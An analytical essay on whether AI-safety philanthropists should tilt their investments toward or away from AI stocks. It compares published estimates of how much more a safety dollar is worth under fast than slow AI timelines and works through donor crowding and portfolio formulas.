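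In *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)*, Dickens asks whether a bet on fast AI would pay off in time to be useful. He lists four ways it could fail. Markets might not react before AI takes off, the donor might be unable to spend the gains fast enough to prevent extinction, AI might make everyone so rich that money is irrelevant, or the market might already have priced everything correctly. He guesses that the bet has a 25 percent chance of working, but says he hasn't thought seriously about the number.

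Two of the four failures, unspendable gains and irrelevant money, amount to saying that a dollar is worth nothing in some fast worlds. Averaging over those worlds can bring R down a lot. If a usable dollar does three times as much good in a fast world as in a slow one, but only one fast world in four leaves the donor able to use it, R is 0.75. (Dickens's 25 percent can't simply be plugged in here, because it also covers the two failures that are about market prices.)

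A reply to Dickens goes further, suggesting that anyone who thinks things look grim enough under short timelines should perhaps invest on the assumption that a recession, or something else, will pop the AI bubble and lengthen timelines. This means investing for the scenarios in which success still seems possible, and it is one of the plainest statements of the case for mission leveraging in AI.

The argument is also one sentence in a comment thread, with no numbers, and it assumes that a bust would delay AI by enough to matter. That is plausible, since start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money and the big companies would buy fewer chips. But if the bust delayed AI by only a year or two, a donor who thought safety work was hopeless under fast progress would have little reason to be more hopeful.

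### Donor crowding

Delaney's first reason for acting on short timelines is neglectedness. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each of them counts for more. Money, however, could be more neglected if AI progress is slow, because much of the money that might go to AI safety belongs to people who own shares in AI companies. When AI booms, these donors are rich and another donor's dollar adds little to what they can already fund, an effect called *donor crowding*. They have much less to give when AI disappoints.

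The sums are very large. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up three pools of charitable money at May 2026 valuations.

| Source | How Ransohoff worked it out | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI | 26 percent of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth | 80 percent of a 13 percent stake in a $900 billion company | about $90 billion |
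| Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches | an earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because the company's value had more than doubled | about $60 billion |

That makes about $370 billion. At 10 percent a year, the donors would give away $37 billion annually. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15 percent, they would give around $100 billion a year. Americans now give roughly $600 billion a year to charity. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, uses a similar range of $50 to $100 billion, and one post in the series credits Ransohoff's figure.

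These totals move with share prices. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each Anthropic co-founder. The estimate left out talks about a much higher valuation than the previous $183 billion. On that estimate, the seven co-founders' pledge of 80 percent would be worth about $21 billion. Four months later, Ransohoff put it at $90 billion. The total could fall just as quickly, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than any single estimate suggests, because everything depends on two potentially volatile companies.

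Pledges also don't always become grants. The Giving Pledge is a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth. Given its record, Alex Hughes-Smith of the Mulago Foundation, which funds charities in poor countries, writes in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (2026) that his foundation "wouldn't bet the farm on those numbers". The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI.

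*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much money donors would make available for AI safety, starting with their gross assets and subtracting what they can't yet sell, won't pay out or would rather give to other causes. In the middle scenario, the yearly amount available for safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. The field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028 and couldn't absorb the full amount until 2033. By 2035 it could use $14.86 billion, more than twice what donors would offer.

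If this is roughly right, an extra safety dollar would be worth very little in a world where transformative AI arrives around 2030, because donors would already be offering seven times what the field can use. It would be worth more in the mid-2030s. But Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, and its core result comes from only two sources of wealth, which tend to rise and fall together.

Crowding is easy to add to the value ratio. Let R₀ be the ratio if total safety spending were the same in both worlds, and let S_f and S_s be what other donors actually spend in the fast and slow worlds. Then

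$$R = R_0 \left(\frac{S_s}{S_f}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose a donor holds the usual view and puts R₀ at 3. If other donors have five times as much to spend in the fast world and gamma is 1, R is 0.6. This donor should lean toward assets that pay off when progress is slow, even though a dollar would do more good under fast progress if everyone else's spending were the same in both worlds. A fivefold difference is plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose by about that much between the $183 billion round and Ransohoff's essay.

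Crowding may be weaker than this for several reasons, the first of which is timing. In Chuzeville's middle scenario the money arrives in 2028, so if transformative AI came in 2027, donors would hold valuable assets but have little cash to give. Safety work would then be short of money as well as people. R may well be above 1 if progress is extremely fast and below 1 if it is only fast.

Slow progress toward transformative AI doesn't have to mean poor AI companies. They could earn a great deal from ordinary software for twenty years, and their founders' foundations would keep whatever they hadn't managed to spend. Chuzeville's model projects a backlog of about $20 billion in unspent money by 2032, enough to fill a funding gap of the size it projects for 2035 for about two and a half years. So crowding mainly supports leveraging if slow progress comes with a fall in AI share prices.

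*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the worry that there could be a crash even if AI progress is fast. Safety work would then be short of money just when there was an emergency to deal with. Money from AI companies also can't pay for everything. An evaluator who inspects OpenAI's models can hardly take grants from a foundation that owns a quarter of OpenAI, so independent funding might stay scarce however large the boom.

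### Should most of the money wait for the intelligence explosion?

In their July conversation, MacAskill and Davidson argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion instead of before it. They think donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, which the market doesn't seem to price in, and that AI labour would let the same money achieve more during the explosion. They also expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They consider the objections that new money might crowd out these donors' money, that overspending attracts grifters, and that donors' values may drift during a long wait. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

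Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund charitable projects, replied on August 7 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026). The reply reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure was 30 to 50 percent. The reply is the only source for the 5 percent figure.

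Carol N's main argument is that other donors will crowd out those who wait. The people who expect an AI boom have already invested in AI, so their fortunes will grow as fast as any patient donor's. She imagines a donor with $1 billion who could supply half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other AI-rich donors are preparing to give also grows tenfold. The donor's $10 billion is then "a drop in a trillion-a-year bucket", and their share of funding falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

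The donor's share of funding falls less if the comparison covers the same causes throughout. A billion dollars can be half of the funding only in a narrow field such as AI safety, since all American giving is hundreds of times larger, but the $100 billion a year would go to charity of every kind. If Chuzeville's $6.84 billion a year for safety is also multiplied by ten, the donor's $10 billion would be about 13 percent of the total. That is still a fourfold fall from half, enough to cancel a good part of the tenfold gain.

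She also argues that charities need years to learn what they are doing and earn trust, and that donors need practice, so giving now creates better things to fund in one to five years. Money meant to influence elections has to be spent before they happen, and she expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American election alone. She also doubts that people will still be in charge by the time MacAskill's donor starts spending. Handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over.

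A comment under her post quotes a harsher view from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He thinks that by then either people will be dead or have lost control, or they will be winning and have plenty of funding, so late money does little good. Carol N replies that part of the disagreement comes from MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in quality. If so, steering toward the best future could be worth more than preventing extinction, and a donor might see better how to steer once the explosion has begun.

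They disagree about whether to spend before or during an intelligence explosion, whereas R compares an explosion that comes soon with one that comes late. MacAskill and Davidson's argument is a reason to put a higher value on money spent during the explosion in both worlds, since the slow world eventually gets cheap AI labour too. Their prediction of 10 to 100 times returns is a reason to own AI shares whatever R is, because it implies that the market underprices them. A donor could accept both claims and still think a dollar does more good in the slow world.

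Believing that the best futures are worth aiming for doesn't determine R either. Delaney thinks those futures may be easier to reach on longer timelines, because there is more time to prepare, but adds that autocracies, notably China, may also be more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer.

The Manifund position implies a lower R for savings. If AI-rich donors will give heavily when AI progress is fast, money saved for that world does little good, and money saved for a slow world does more. Carol N's remedy is to give sooner, but a donor who spends 30 to 50 percent of the budget by 2029 still has to choose assets for the rest. A donor who believes her crowding argument has a reason to hold assets that AI-rich donors don't already own. A donor who follows MacAskill has to choose assets for 95 percent of the budget, so a mistake about R would matter more.

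## How much more is a safety dollar worth in fast worlds than in slow ones?

The few people who have put numbers on R disagree on whether it is above or below 1, and nearly all their inputs are guesses. One assumed a value of 10. Others published figures on related questions, such as how good the future is likely to be or how fast a foundation should spend, and R has to be worked out from those.

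### A tenfold guess

The boldest figure comes from a spreadsheet a forum user posted in a discussion of mission hedging. The user assumed that money is 10 times as useful if timelines are short as it is if they are long, and that extra money has logarithmic returns. The user also assumed that AI companies return 20 percent a year for ten years if timelines are short, and less than the world market if timelines are long, so that their average return is no higher than the market's. Under these assumptions, holding AI companies instead of the market is worth as much as an extra 2 percent return every year.

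The factor of 10 is an input, and the user gave no argument for it, warning that the choice of parameters was quick. The spreadsheet also needs a probability of short timelines. The figures in the discussion fit together if it is about 2 percent, with the market returning 5 percent and AI companies returning 4.7 percent when timelines are long. The gain is then

$$\frac{0.02\times 10\times \ln\frac{1.20}{1.05}\;-\;0.98\times\ln\frac{1.05}{1.047}}{0.02\times 10+0.98}\approx 0.020,$$

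which matches the 2 percent. So the hedge looks good largely because it costs only 0.3 points a year when timelines are long.

Dickens replied that the cost should be much higher because of *volatility drag*. A fund that falls 30 percent and then rises 30 percent has lost 9 percent, so of two funds with the same average yearly return, the more volatile one grows more slowly. The compound (geometric) return is roughly the average yearly return minus half the variance. If the market has a volatility of 15 percent and compounds at 5 percent, its average yearly return is about 6.1 percent. An AI portfolio with the same average and twice the volatility compounds at only 1.6 percent. If it still returns 20 percent under short timelines, that leaves 1.3 percent under long ones, and Dickens found that the hedge then loses 1.1 percent a year. He was only about 60 percent confident that he had set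 up the calculation correctly.

The spreadsheet's author answered that an investor could offset the extra risk by holding fewer shares overall. Dickens also wrote a solver to find the best mix of AI companies and the world market. With settings he called fairly arbitrary, it put 8.2 percent of the portfolio in AI companies.

He added that money might plausibly be 100 times as valuable under short timelines, which would make the hedge worth 24 percent a year even on his pessimistic figures. The 24 percent figure can't be an ordinary yearly return, because the AI portfolio beats the market by only 15 points in its best case. The formula above gives about 8 percent. On Dickens's figures, it also gives a break-even R of about 13 for moving everything into AI companies. Their argument was about returns, so R = 10 remained a guess.

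### What Dickens's own model implies

Dickens's main assumption in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* is that the marginal value of money is proportional to AI progress. He doesn't state a value of R, but we can derive one from this assumption, and the result depends on how he measures progress.

His first approach is to estimate how much progress varies. The revenue of American industries, weighted by size, varied by 18 to 20 percent a year, and scores on AI benchmarks by about 15 percent (until 2003 the benchmark data consisted only of chess ratings). Forecasts of when AI will arrive gave 4 to 9 percent. If these are all yearly figures and the variations are independent from year to year, then after ten years a world one standard deviation ahead of the average has e^(2σ√10) times as much progress as a world one standard deviation behind, where σ is the yearly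 variation. This makes R about 1.3 at the low end of his range, 2.7 for the benchmarks and 3.5 at the high end.

He also used the forecasts directly. In April 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 22 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One standard deviation later was 59 years, and one standard deviation earlier works out at 8 years. In Dickens's urn argument, the value of extra research is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so R between the 8-year and 59-year worlds is 59/8, or about 7.

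The second approach is closer to what a donor needs, since it measures time until AGI instead of company revenue. But the forecasts are now more than four years old, and the approach relies entirely on the urn. Dickens thought there was a 20 percent chance he had missed a critical consideration, and that it was as likely to favour hedging as not.

### Forethought's three dates

The most careful published numbers are in Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026). Taylor and MacAskill set aside how likely each timeline is and ask how much good someone can do if it happens. Their scenarios differ in when AI systems can do all AI research and development without people.

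- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and better software quickly makes AI far more capable. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The safety community is fairly rich but probably can't spend most of its money in time.
- **End of 2035.** An American developer is still the likeliest leader, though China may have caught up. Progress may have been steady but slower, or investment may have collapsed for a while. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at about today's level.
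- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to learn and save, but it may lack good ways to spend its money if the field is crowded or the important work is in China.

Taylor and MacAskill then estimate how good the future would be in each scenario if AI doesn't take over. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding several failures. Each of them guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the earlier ones were avoided, and multiplied these probabilities.

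| Chance of success at each step | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
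| People reflect well on their values and reach good compromises | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, where 1 is the best achievable** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

In the first row, for example, Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over every other country by 2027 at 10 percent, and the chance that a tiny group then takes control at about 50 percent. For the United States, the figures are 85 percent and 22 percent. The two routes to extreme concentration of power add up to about 24 percent, leaving a 76 percent chance of avoiding it. By 2045 the American risk of a coup is down to 7 percent, but China is far more likely to be the country in front, and the chance of avoiding that outcome is back to about its 2027 level.

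The two authors differ by a factor of three to five, depending on the scenario, on how good the future is likely to be, mostly because MacAskill gives some weight to a strict standard for "good enough" values. Only the ratios between scenarios matter for R, and on these they are closer. A future without AI takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much under 2035 as under 2027 for Taylor, and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times as much for MacAskill. Both put 2045 well below 2035, by a factor of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. (Taylor's four guesses for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her 1.93 to about 1.75.)

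Most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the last two steps, about values and reflection. The later date raises the first step by only 5 to 8 percent, but raises the third by 14 to 22 percent and the fourth by 10 to 21 percent. The authors had the least basis for their estimates of the last two steps. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about the fourth.

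They also acknowledge that the total is uncertain. They first thought longer timelines probably meant a better future, but changed their minds after considering how much more influence China might have by then. They write that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily have led them to rank 2027 highest.

### From the value of the future to the value of a dollar

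None of this gives R, because Taylor and MacAskill estimated what it is worth to avoid a takeover and not how much a dollar helps to avoid one. They define impact as

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b),$$

where P is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, K is the value of the future if people avoid it, b marks what happens without the donor and x what happens with the donor. The first term is the good done by making takeover less likely. For a dollar spent on that,

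$$R = \frac{\Delta P_f}{\Delta P_s}\times\frac{K_f}{K_s},$$

where ΔP is the cut in takeover risk that one more dollar buys and the subscripts stand for fast and slow. The table of guesses supplies only K. The values of R below come from dividing the published K values and then assuming a ratio for the missing part. They are simple arithmetic, not estimates by Taylor or MacAskill.

| Risk cut per dollar in 2027, compared with the slow world | R, if the slow world is 2035 | R, if the slow world is 2045 |
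|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.65–0.78 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Three times as large | 1.9–2.3 | 3.1–4.5 |
| Proportional to 1 / time remaining (Dickens's urn) | 3.2–3.9 | 10–15 |

For the last row, the time remaining from January 2026, when the note came out, is 2, 10 and 20 years.

The choice of slow world affects R as much as anything else in the table. If a dollar cuts the same amount of risk everywhere, R is below 1 when the alternative to 2027 is 2035 but not when it is 2045, because both authors think the 2045 future is worth no more than the 2027 one. The argument that slow progress leads to a better future therefore supports bets on moderately slow progress, but not bets that pay off mostly if AI takes twenty years.

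The urn row also assumes that the donor can spend the money in 2027 as easily as in 2035. If only part of each dollar is usable in the fast world, R for 2027 against 2035 drops to 1 when that part is between a quarter and a third. The spending limit is therefore at least as important as the guesses about the future, and easier to investigate.

That limit is one reason Taylor and MacAskill advise funders, unlike people who can do safety work immediately, to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. Their advice implies an R below 1 between 2027 and 2035 scenarios, though they don't say how far below.

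The second term of their formula covers grants that improve the future without changing the risk of takeover, such as work on preventing coups. These grants help only if people avoid a takeover, so their value is proportional to P, which both authors think is higher on longer timelines. If P were 60 percent for 2027 and 80 percent for 2045, to take illustrative numbers, R for these grants would be 0.75, provided a dollar did equal good in both cases once takeover was avoided. They were unsure whether it would, and tentatively advise people doing this work to focus on 2045. So a donor who funds both kinds of work may have two values of R, one above 1 and one below.

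### A model of what money buys

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to model how much risk a dollar removes, which Taylor and MacAskill leave out. In their model, a single funder chooses every year how much to save and how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. They then use a computer to search for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, after a small discount for other disasters that could make the work pointless.

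With their best guesses and a starting fund of $4 billion, the discounted chance of success is 31.7 percent. It is 21.9 percent with $2 billion, 33.2 percent with $4.4 billion, and 66.8 percent with $40 billion. The second $2 billion adds about 4.9 percentage points per billion, while the money between $6 billion and $40 billion adds about 0.8. This decline is roughly what a gamma of 1 would produce, despite the S-shaped curve.

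Those runs all use the same timelines. To get R, someone would have to add a little money to a run where AGI probably arrives around 2030 and to another where it probably arrives around 2050, then compare the gains. The published results vary money and timelines separately, so they don't include this comparison.

One of the inputs does bear on R directly. Cook and Corlouer guess that in 2022 a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence over AI developers as it did in 2015, and that competition will eventually push this down to 2 percent of the 2015 level. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more". On these guesses, R for money spent on influence could reach 0.6/0.02 = 30, if the slow world comes late enough for influence per dollar to fall that far. Their 90 percent interval for the 2 percent figure runs from 0.1 to 10 percent, which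 would put this upper limit on R between 6 and 600.

They also found that funders who expect AGI soon usually shouldn't save money in case it comes late. Saving makes sense only if the chance of success is low but rises steeply after an amount of preparation achievable within a few decades, the risk of other disasters in the meantime is small, and influence either stays affordable or isn't very important. This case is close to the steep S-curve that makes R low.

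But the result is weaker evidence about R than it seems, because it also depends on the funder's own odds. A funder who is 80 percent sure of short timelines should prioritize the fast world at any R above 0.25. Those odds cancel out for an investor at fair market prices, so the same funder could sensibly spend this year's budget on the fast world and still hold savings that pay off in the slow one.

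The model has other weaknesses as a source for R. It leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest flaw, especially for long timelines. Its $4 billion starting fund was also a share of the $32.3 billion in wealth that they counted, and $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published.

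A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has a worse problem for this purpose because it assumes that a donor can instantly turn any amount of money into research. That leaves out the training delay and the limits on hiring, which are among the best reasons to think R might be below 1.

### What funders think money can buy

Funders and their advisers have mostly published views on how much money the field can use, without giving R. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) is optimistic. It estimates that the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety, and expects that ratio to fall as more people worry. Safety spending was then in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while nonprofits spent about $10 billion a year on climate change, which suggests that a cause can absorb a lot of money if it has time to grow.

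If safety spending keeps pace with AI spending, and AI spending is ten times higher in the fast world, then safety spending is ten times higher there too. At gamma = 1, this crowding would reduce the guessed R of 10 to 1.

*We need unhobbled donors* is more pessimistic about late money. It questions whether more capital will be useful at all in 2028 or 2029 if timelines are short, because new donors may not be ready to give before the decisive period. It therefore advises existing donors to give early, since it considers giving too early a much smaller mistake than giving too late. The advice is about this year's grants, but it implies that savings have a low value in the fast world.

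In Chuzeville's scenario, large amounts of AI wealth go to safety from 2028. In 2028 donors offer about 7.4 times what the field can use, and in 2035 they offer about 0.46 times. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to that ratio, a dollar in 2028 is worth about one-sixteenth of a dollar in 2035. Even an R of 10 before crowding would fall to about 0.6. This rough calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares two years in a single scenario and a donor in 2028 could save the surplus. But it shows that assumptions about other donors can outweigh everything in the Forethought table.

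### The estimates side by side

| Source of the figure | Worlds compared | R | How solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum spreadsheet | Short and long timelines | 10; Dickens thought 100 plausible | Assumed, with no argument |
| Dickens, variation in progress | One standard deviation ahead and behind, after ten years | 1.3–3.5 | Historical data, but an assumed link to the value of money |
| Dickens, forecasts | AGI in 8 years and in 59 | About 7 | Forecasts from 2022, same assumed link |
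| Forethought, equal risk cut per dollar | 2027 and 2035 | 0.65–0.78 | Two people's guesses about the future, plus an assumption |
| Forethought, equal risk cut per dollar | 2027 and 2045 | 1.0–1.5 | As above |
| Forethought, three times the risk cut in 2027 | 2027 and 2035 | 1.9–2.3 | As above |
| Forethought's advice to funders | 2027 and 2035 | Below 1 | A judgment without a number |
| Cook and Corlouer, price of influence | 2022 and the distant future | Up to 30 | A guess, and only for influence |
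| Chuzeville, crowding alone | 2028 and 2035 | About 0.06 | A scenario model, gamma = 1 |

The rows can't simply be averaged because they compare different pairs of worlds, and the last two each cover only one influence on R. For worlds less than about a decade apart, a range of 0.5 to 5 seems fair, and a much narrower one would be hard to defend. These sources don't justify confidence that R is 10.

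The sources are also less independent than the number of rows suggests. Two of the rows are by Dickens, who argued with a third row's author. MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments in his column of guesses, and Delaney, who compiled the arguments on both sides, commented on drafts of their note. Cook and Corlouer and the Forethought note both take growth figures from Benjamin Todd. All of these people belong to, or write for, the small community that funds AI safety. If its members share a mistake about how research improves safety, most of the estimates probably contain it.

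Better evidence is possible for some of the inputs. Grantmakers have records of what they funded and what they turned down, and could use them to compare the value of the last grant they approved each year with that of the first. The collapse of FTX is a useful test because it cut the field's funding suddenly, for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Following the projects that lost their funding would show how much the marginal dollar had achieved, which bears on gamma. Somebody could also run Cook and Corlouer's model, whose code is public, with a little more money under each timeline, although the result would be reliable only if the model's roughly 40 inputs were.

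Another option is to ask a few dozen grantmakers how many dollars in a 2035 world they would accept in exchange for one dollar in a 2027 world. It would help to ask separate questions about reducing takeover risk and improving the future, and to distinguish money that arrives one year before the decisive period from money that arrives five years before. Their answers would still be guesses, but informed by watching organisations try to spend money quickly. There are no records to check for the value of the future itself, so guesses like Taylor's and MacAskill's may be the best anyone can do.

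## How much does the best portfolio change when the assumptions change?

If R could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, a donor needs to know how much worse a portfolio based on the wrong value would be. The two-state rule can't be used to work this out, because it assumes an asset that tracks AI progress perfectly. Real AI shares also move for many other reasons, so a donor who buys them for the mission takes on unrelated risk too. A version of the portfolio problem with continuous returns includes that risk.

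### The mission term

Suppose a donor puts a fraction w of their money into a basket of AI stocks, keeps the rest in cash, and trades continually to hold w constant. The basket earns μ a year more than cash on average, and its *volatility*, the standard deviation of its yearly return, is σ. Impact per dollar, measured at a fixed level of spending, also varies randomly, with a yearly volatility of s, and its changes have a correlation of ρ with the basket's returns. The basket's value and impact per dollar are both *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

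With W for the money and I for impact per dollar, the donor wants to maximise

$$E\left[\,I\cdot\frac{W^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The average of a lognormal quantity depends only on the mean and variance of its logarithm. After T years the logarithm of W has variance w²σ²T, and its covariance with the logarithm of I is wρσsT. Putting these in, and dropping everything that doesn't depend on w, leaves a yearly growth rate to maximise:

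$$w\,(\mu+\rho\sigma s)-\tfrac12\gamma\sigma^2w^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=\frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}+\frac{\rho\,s}{\gamma\,\sigma}.$$

The ordinary term, μ/(γσ²), is the textbook share for an investor who cares only about money. The *mission term*, ρs/(γσ), is what the donor adds to that share because the asset tends to pay off when a dollar does more good. If the asset tends to pay off when a dollar does less good, ρ is negative and the mission term lowers the share. Dickens's earlier model of mission-correlated investing has the same solution.

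μ and ρσs also count equally in the growth rate. The product ρσs is the mission-correlated return, which Harris estimated for three cases. For AI stocks held by a safety donor who expects fast progress to make money more useful, it was 1 percent a year (range 0.4 to 3). For SpaceX shares held by a funder of space governance, it was 8 percent (5 to 13). For a risky company that already makes up 30 percent of all the money committed to effective altruism, it was minus 10 percent (minus 24 to minus 2).

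Harris warned readers not to take these numbers literally, and the SpaceX case was more or less hypothetical. The AI estimate rests on Dickens's research, so it doesn't independently confirm Dickens's results. A mission-correlated return of 1 percent a year requires s to be about 13 percent, given Harris's correlation of 0.3 and a volatility of 25 percent for AI stocks.

### From R to a share of the portfolio

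Donors have opinions about R, not s, but one converts into the other. Suppose that AI progress is what drives impact per dollar, and that after ten years the fast world is one standard deviation ahead of the middle and the slow world one behind. About one future in six would be faster than this fast world, and one in six slower than this slow world. The logarithm of impact per dollar then differs by 2s√10 between the two worlds, and this difference is the logarithm of R, apart from its sign. If ρ now stands for the correlation between AI shares and AI progress, the mission term becomes

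$$\frac{\rho\,\ln R}{2\,\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{10}}.$$

The table shows the size of this term for AI shares with 25 percent volatility. The percentages are calculated from assumed inputs and are not published estimates.

| R | Implied s | ρ = 0.5, gamma = 1 | ρ = 0.5, gamma = 2 | ρ = 0.2, gamma = 1 | ρ = 0.2, gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | +73% | +36% | +29% | +15% |
| 5 | 25% | +51% | +25% | +20% | +10% |
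| 3 | 17% | +35% | +17% | +14% | +7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 11% | −22% | −11% | −9% | −4% |
| 1/3 | 17% | −35% | −17% | −14% | −7% |

Each entry is a change from the ordinary portfolio, in percentage points of the donor's money. If an ordinary investor would hold 20 percent in AI shares, a donor with R = 1/3, gamma = 2 and ρ = 0.5 should hold about 3 percent, and a donor with R = 3 should hold about 37 percent.

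The tilt depends on R only through its logarithm, so it grows much more slowly than R does. Raising R from 10 to 100, a value Dickens once thought plausible, only doubles the tilt.

The two-state rule gave a ratio of money between the worlds, R^(1/γ). The tilt in the table produces a comparable ratio. When AI progress ends up one standard deviation ahead, the basket's log return is ahead by ρσ√10 on average. Multiplying by the donor's tilt and doubling, to span both worlds, gives a typical ratio of

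$$\frac{W_f}{W_s}=R^{\,\rho^2/\gamma}.$$

At ρ = 1 this is exactly the two-state rule. The ratio falls quickly as the correlation weakens, because the donor buys less of the asset and each dollar of it tracks AI progress less closely.

| R | gamma | Two-state rule (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.16 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.32 | 1.04 |
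| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With $1 million, R = 3 and gamma = 1, the perfect asset gave $1.5 million in the fast world and $0.5 million in the slow one. With a correlation of 0.5, the best tilt gives roughly $1.14 million and $0.86 million. With a correlation of 0.2, it gives about $1.02 million and $0.98 million, so the donor is barely betting on the speed of AI progress.

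The benefit is also small. Compared with the ordinary portfolio, the best tilt is worth an extra certain return of ρ²s²/(2γ) a year. At γ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.19 percent a year for a donor with R = 3 or R = 1/3, which is less than many actively managed funds charge. At R = 10 it is 0.83 percent. If ρ is 0.2, these figures fall to 0.03 and 0.13 percent.

A donor who tilts as if R were 3 when it is really 1/3 loses 0.57 percent a year compared with not tilting, three times what the tilt would gain if R were 3. So a donor who is 60 percent sure that R is 3, and otherwise expects 1/3, would do worse with this tilt than with none. A tilt about a fifth as large would help a little.

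A donor who is unsure of R should average its logarithm, not R itself. If R is equally likely to be 3 or 1/3, the average logarithm is zero, which implies no tilt. Averaging R directly gives 1.67, which would favour hedging, but averaging the inverse ratio, slow over fast, also gives 1.67 and would favour the opposite.

If a donor spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.5 to 5, the midpoint is about 1.6. With gamma = 2 and ρ = 0.5, this donor should hold about 7 percentage points more in AI shares than an ordinary investor, and the gain is about 0.03 percent a year.

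### Dickens's numbers from 2022

Dickens ran a more detailed version of this calculation in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. The study covers only hedging and includes nothing from after 2022, but it shows which inputs matter.

As a starting point, he guessed that effective altruists had half their money in a few large holdings, mostly American companies, half in diversified investments, and nothing in an AI hedge. He then asked whether a donor who sold a little of the large holdings should put the proceeds into a basket of AI shares or a leveraged diversified portfolio. The leveraged portfolio would have a volatility of 30 percent, about twice that of the world stock market. He studied this small step rather than the ideal final portfolio because he expected the community to need at least ten years to reach it.

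Besides the estimates of 4 to 20 percent a year for the volatility of AI progress, he tried one based on growth in the size of AI models. It ranged from 7 to 51 percent, depending on the assumed relationship between size and performance. He had more trust in the 15 percent figure estimated directly from benchmarks.

The correlations were harder to estimate. Since funds that specialise in AI were too new to test, Dickens compared revenue growth with share returns for each of 66 industries from 1973 to 2013. The average correlation was 0.21. After he subtracted the market as a whole from both, it was 0.04.

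That second figure matters to a donor who already owns the general market, because moving money from other shares to AI shares adds exposure only to the part of their movement that is independent of the market. With a correlation of 0.04, a volatility of 20 percent for that part and gamma = 2, the mission term is under 2 points at R = 3 and under 4 points at R = 10.

He then compared semiconductor shares with benchmark scores from 2008 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.17. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, it was 0.15. The correlations with the number of parameters in large models were 0.52 and 0.50. He concluded that semiconductor shares were no better a hedge than the index, and took 0.5 as an upper limit on the correlation for a carefully built portfolio. He was 85 percent confident that nobody could do better without paying for it. An investment bank could in principle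 sell a contract that pays out when AI progress speeds up, but he expected its price to cancel out the benefit.

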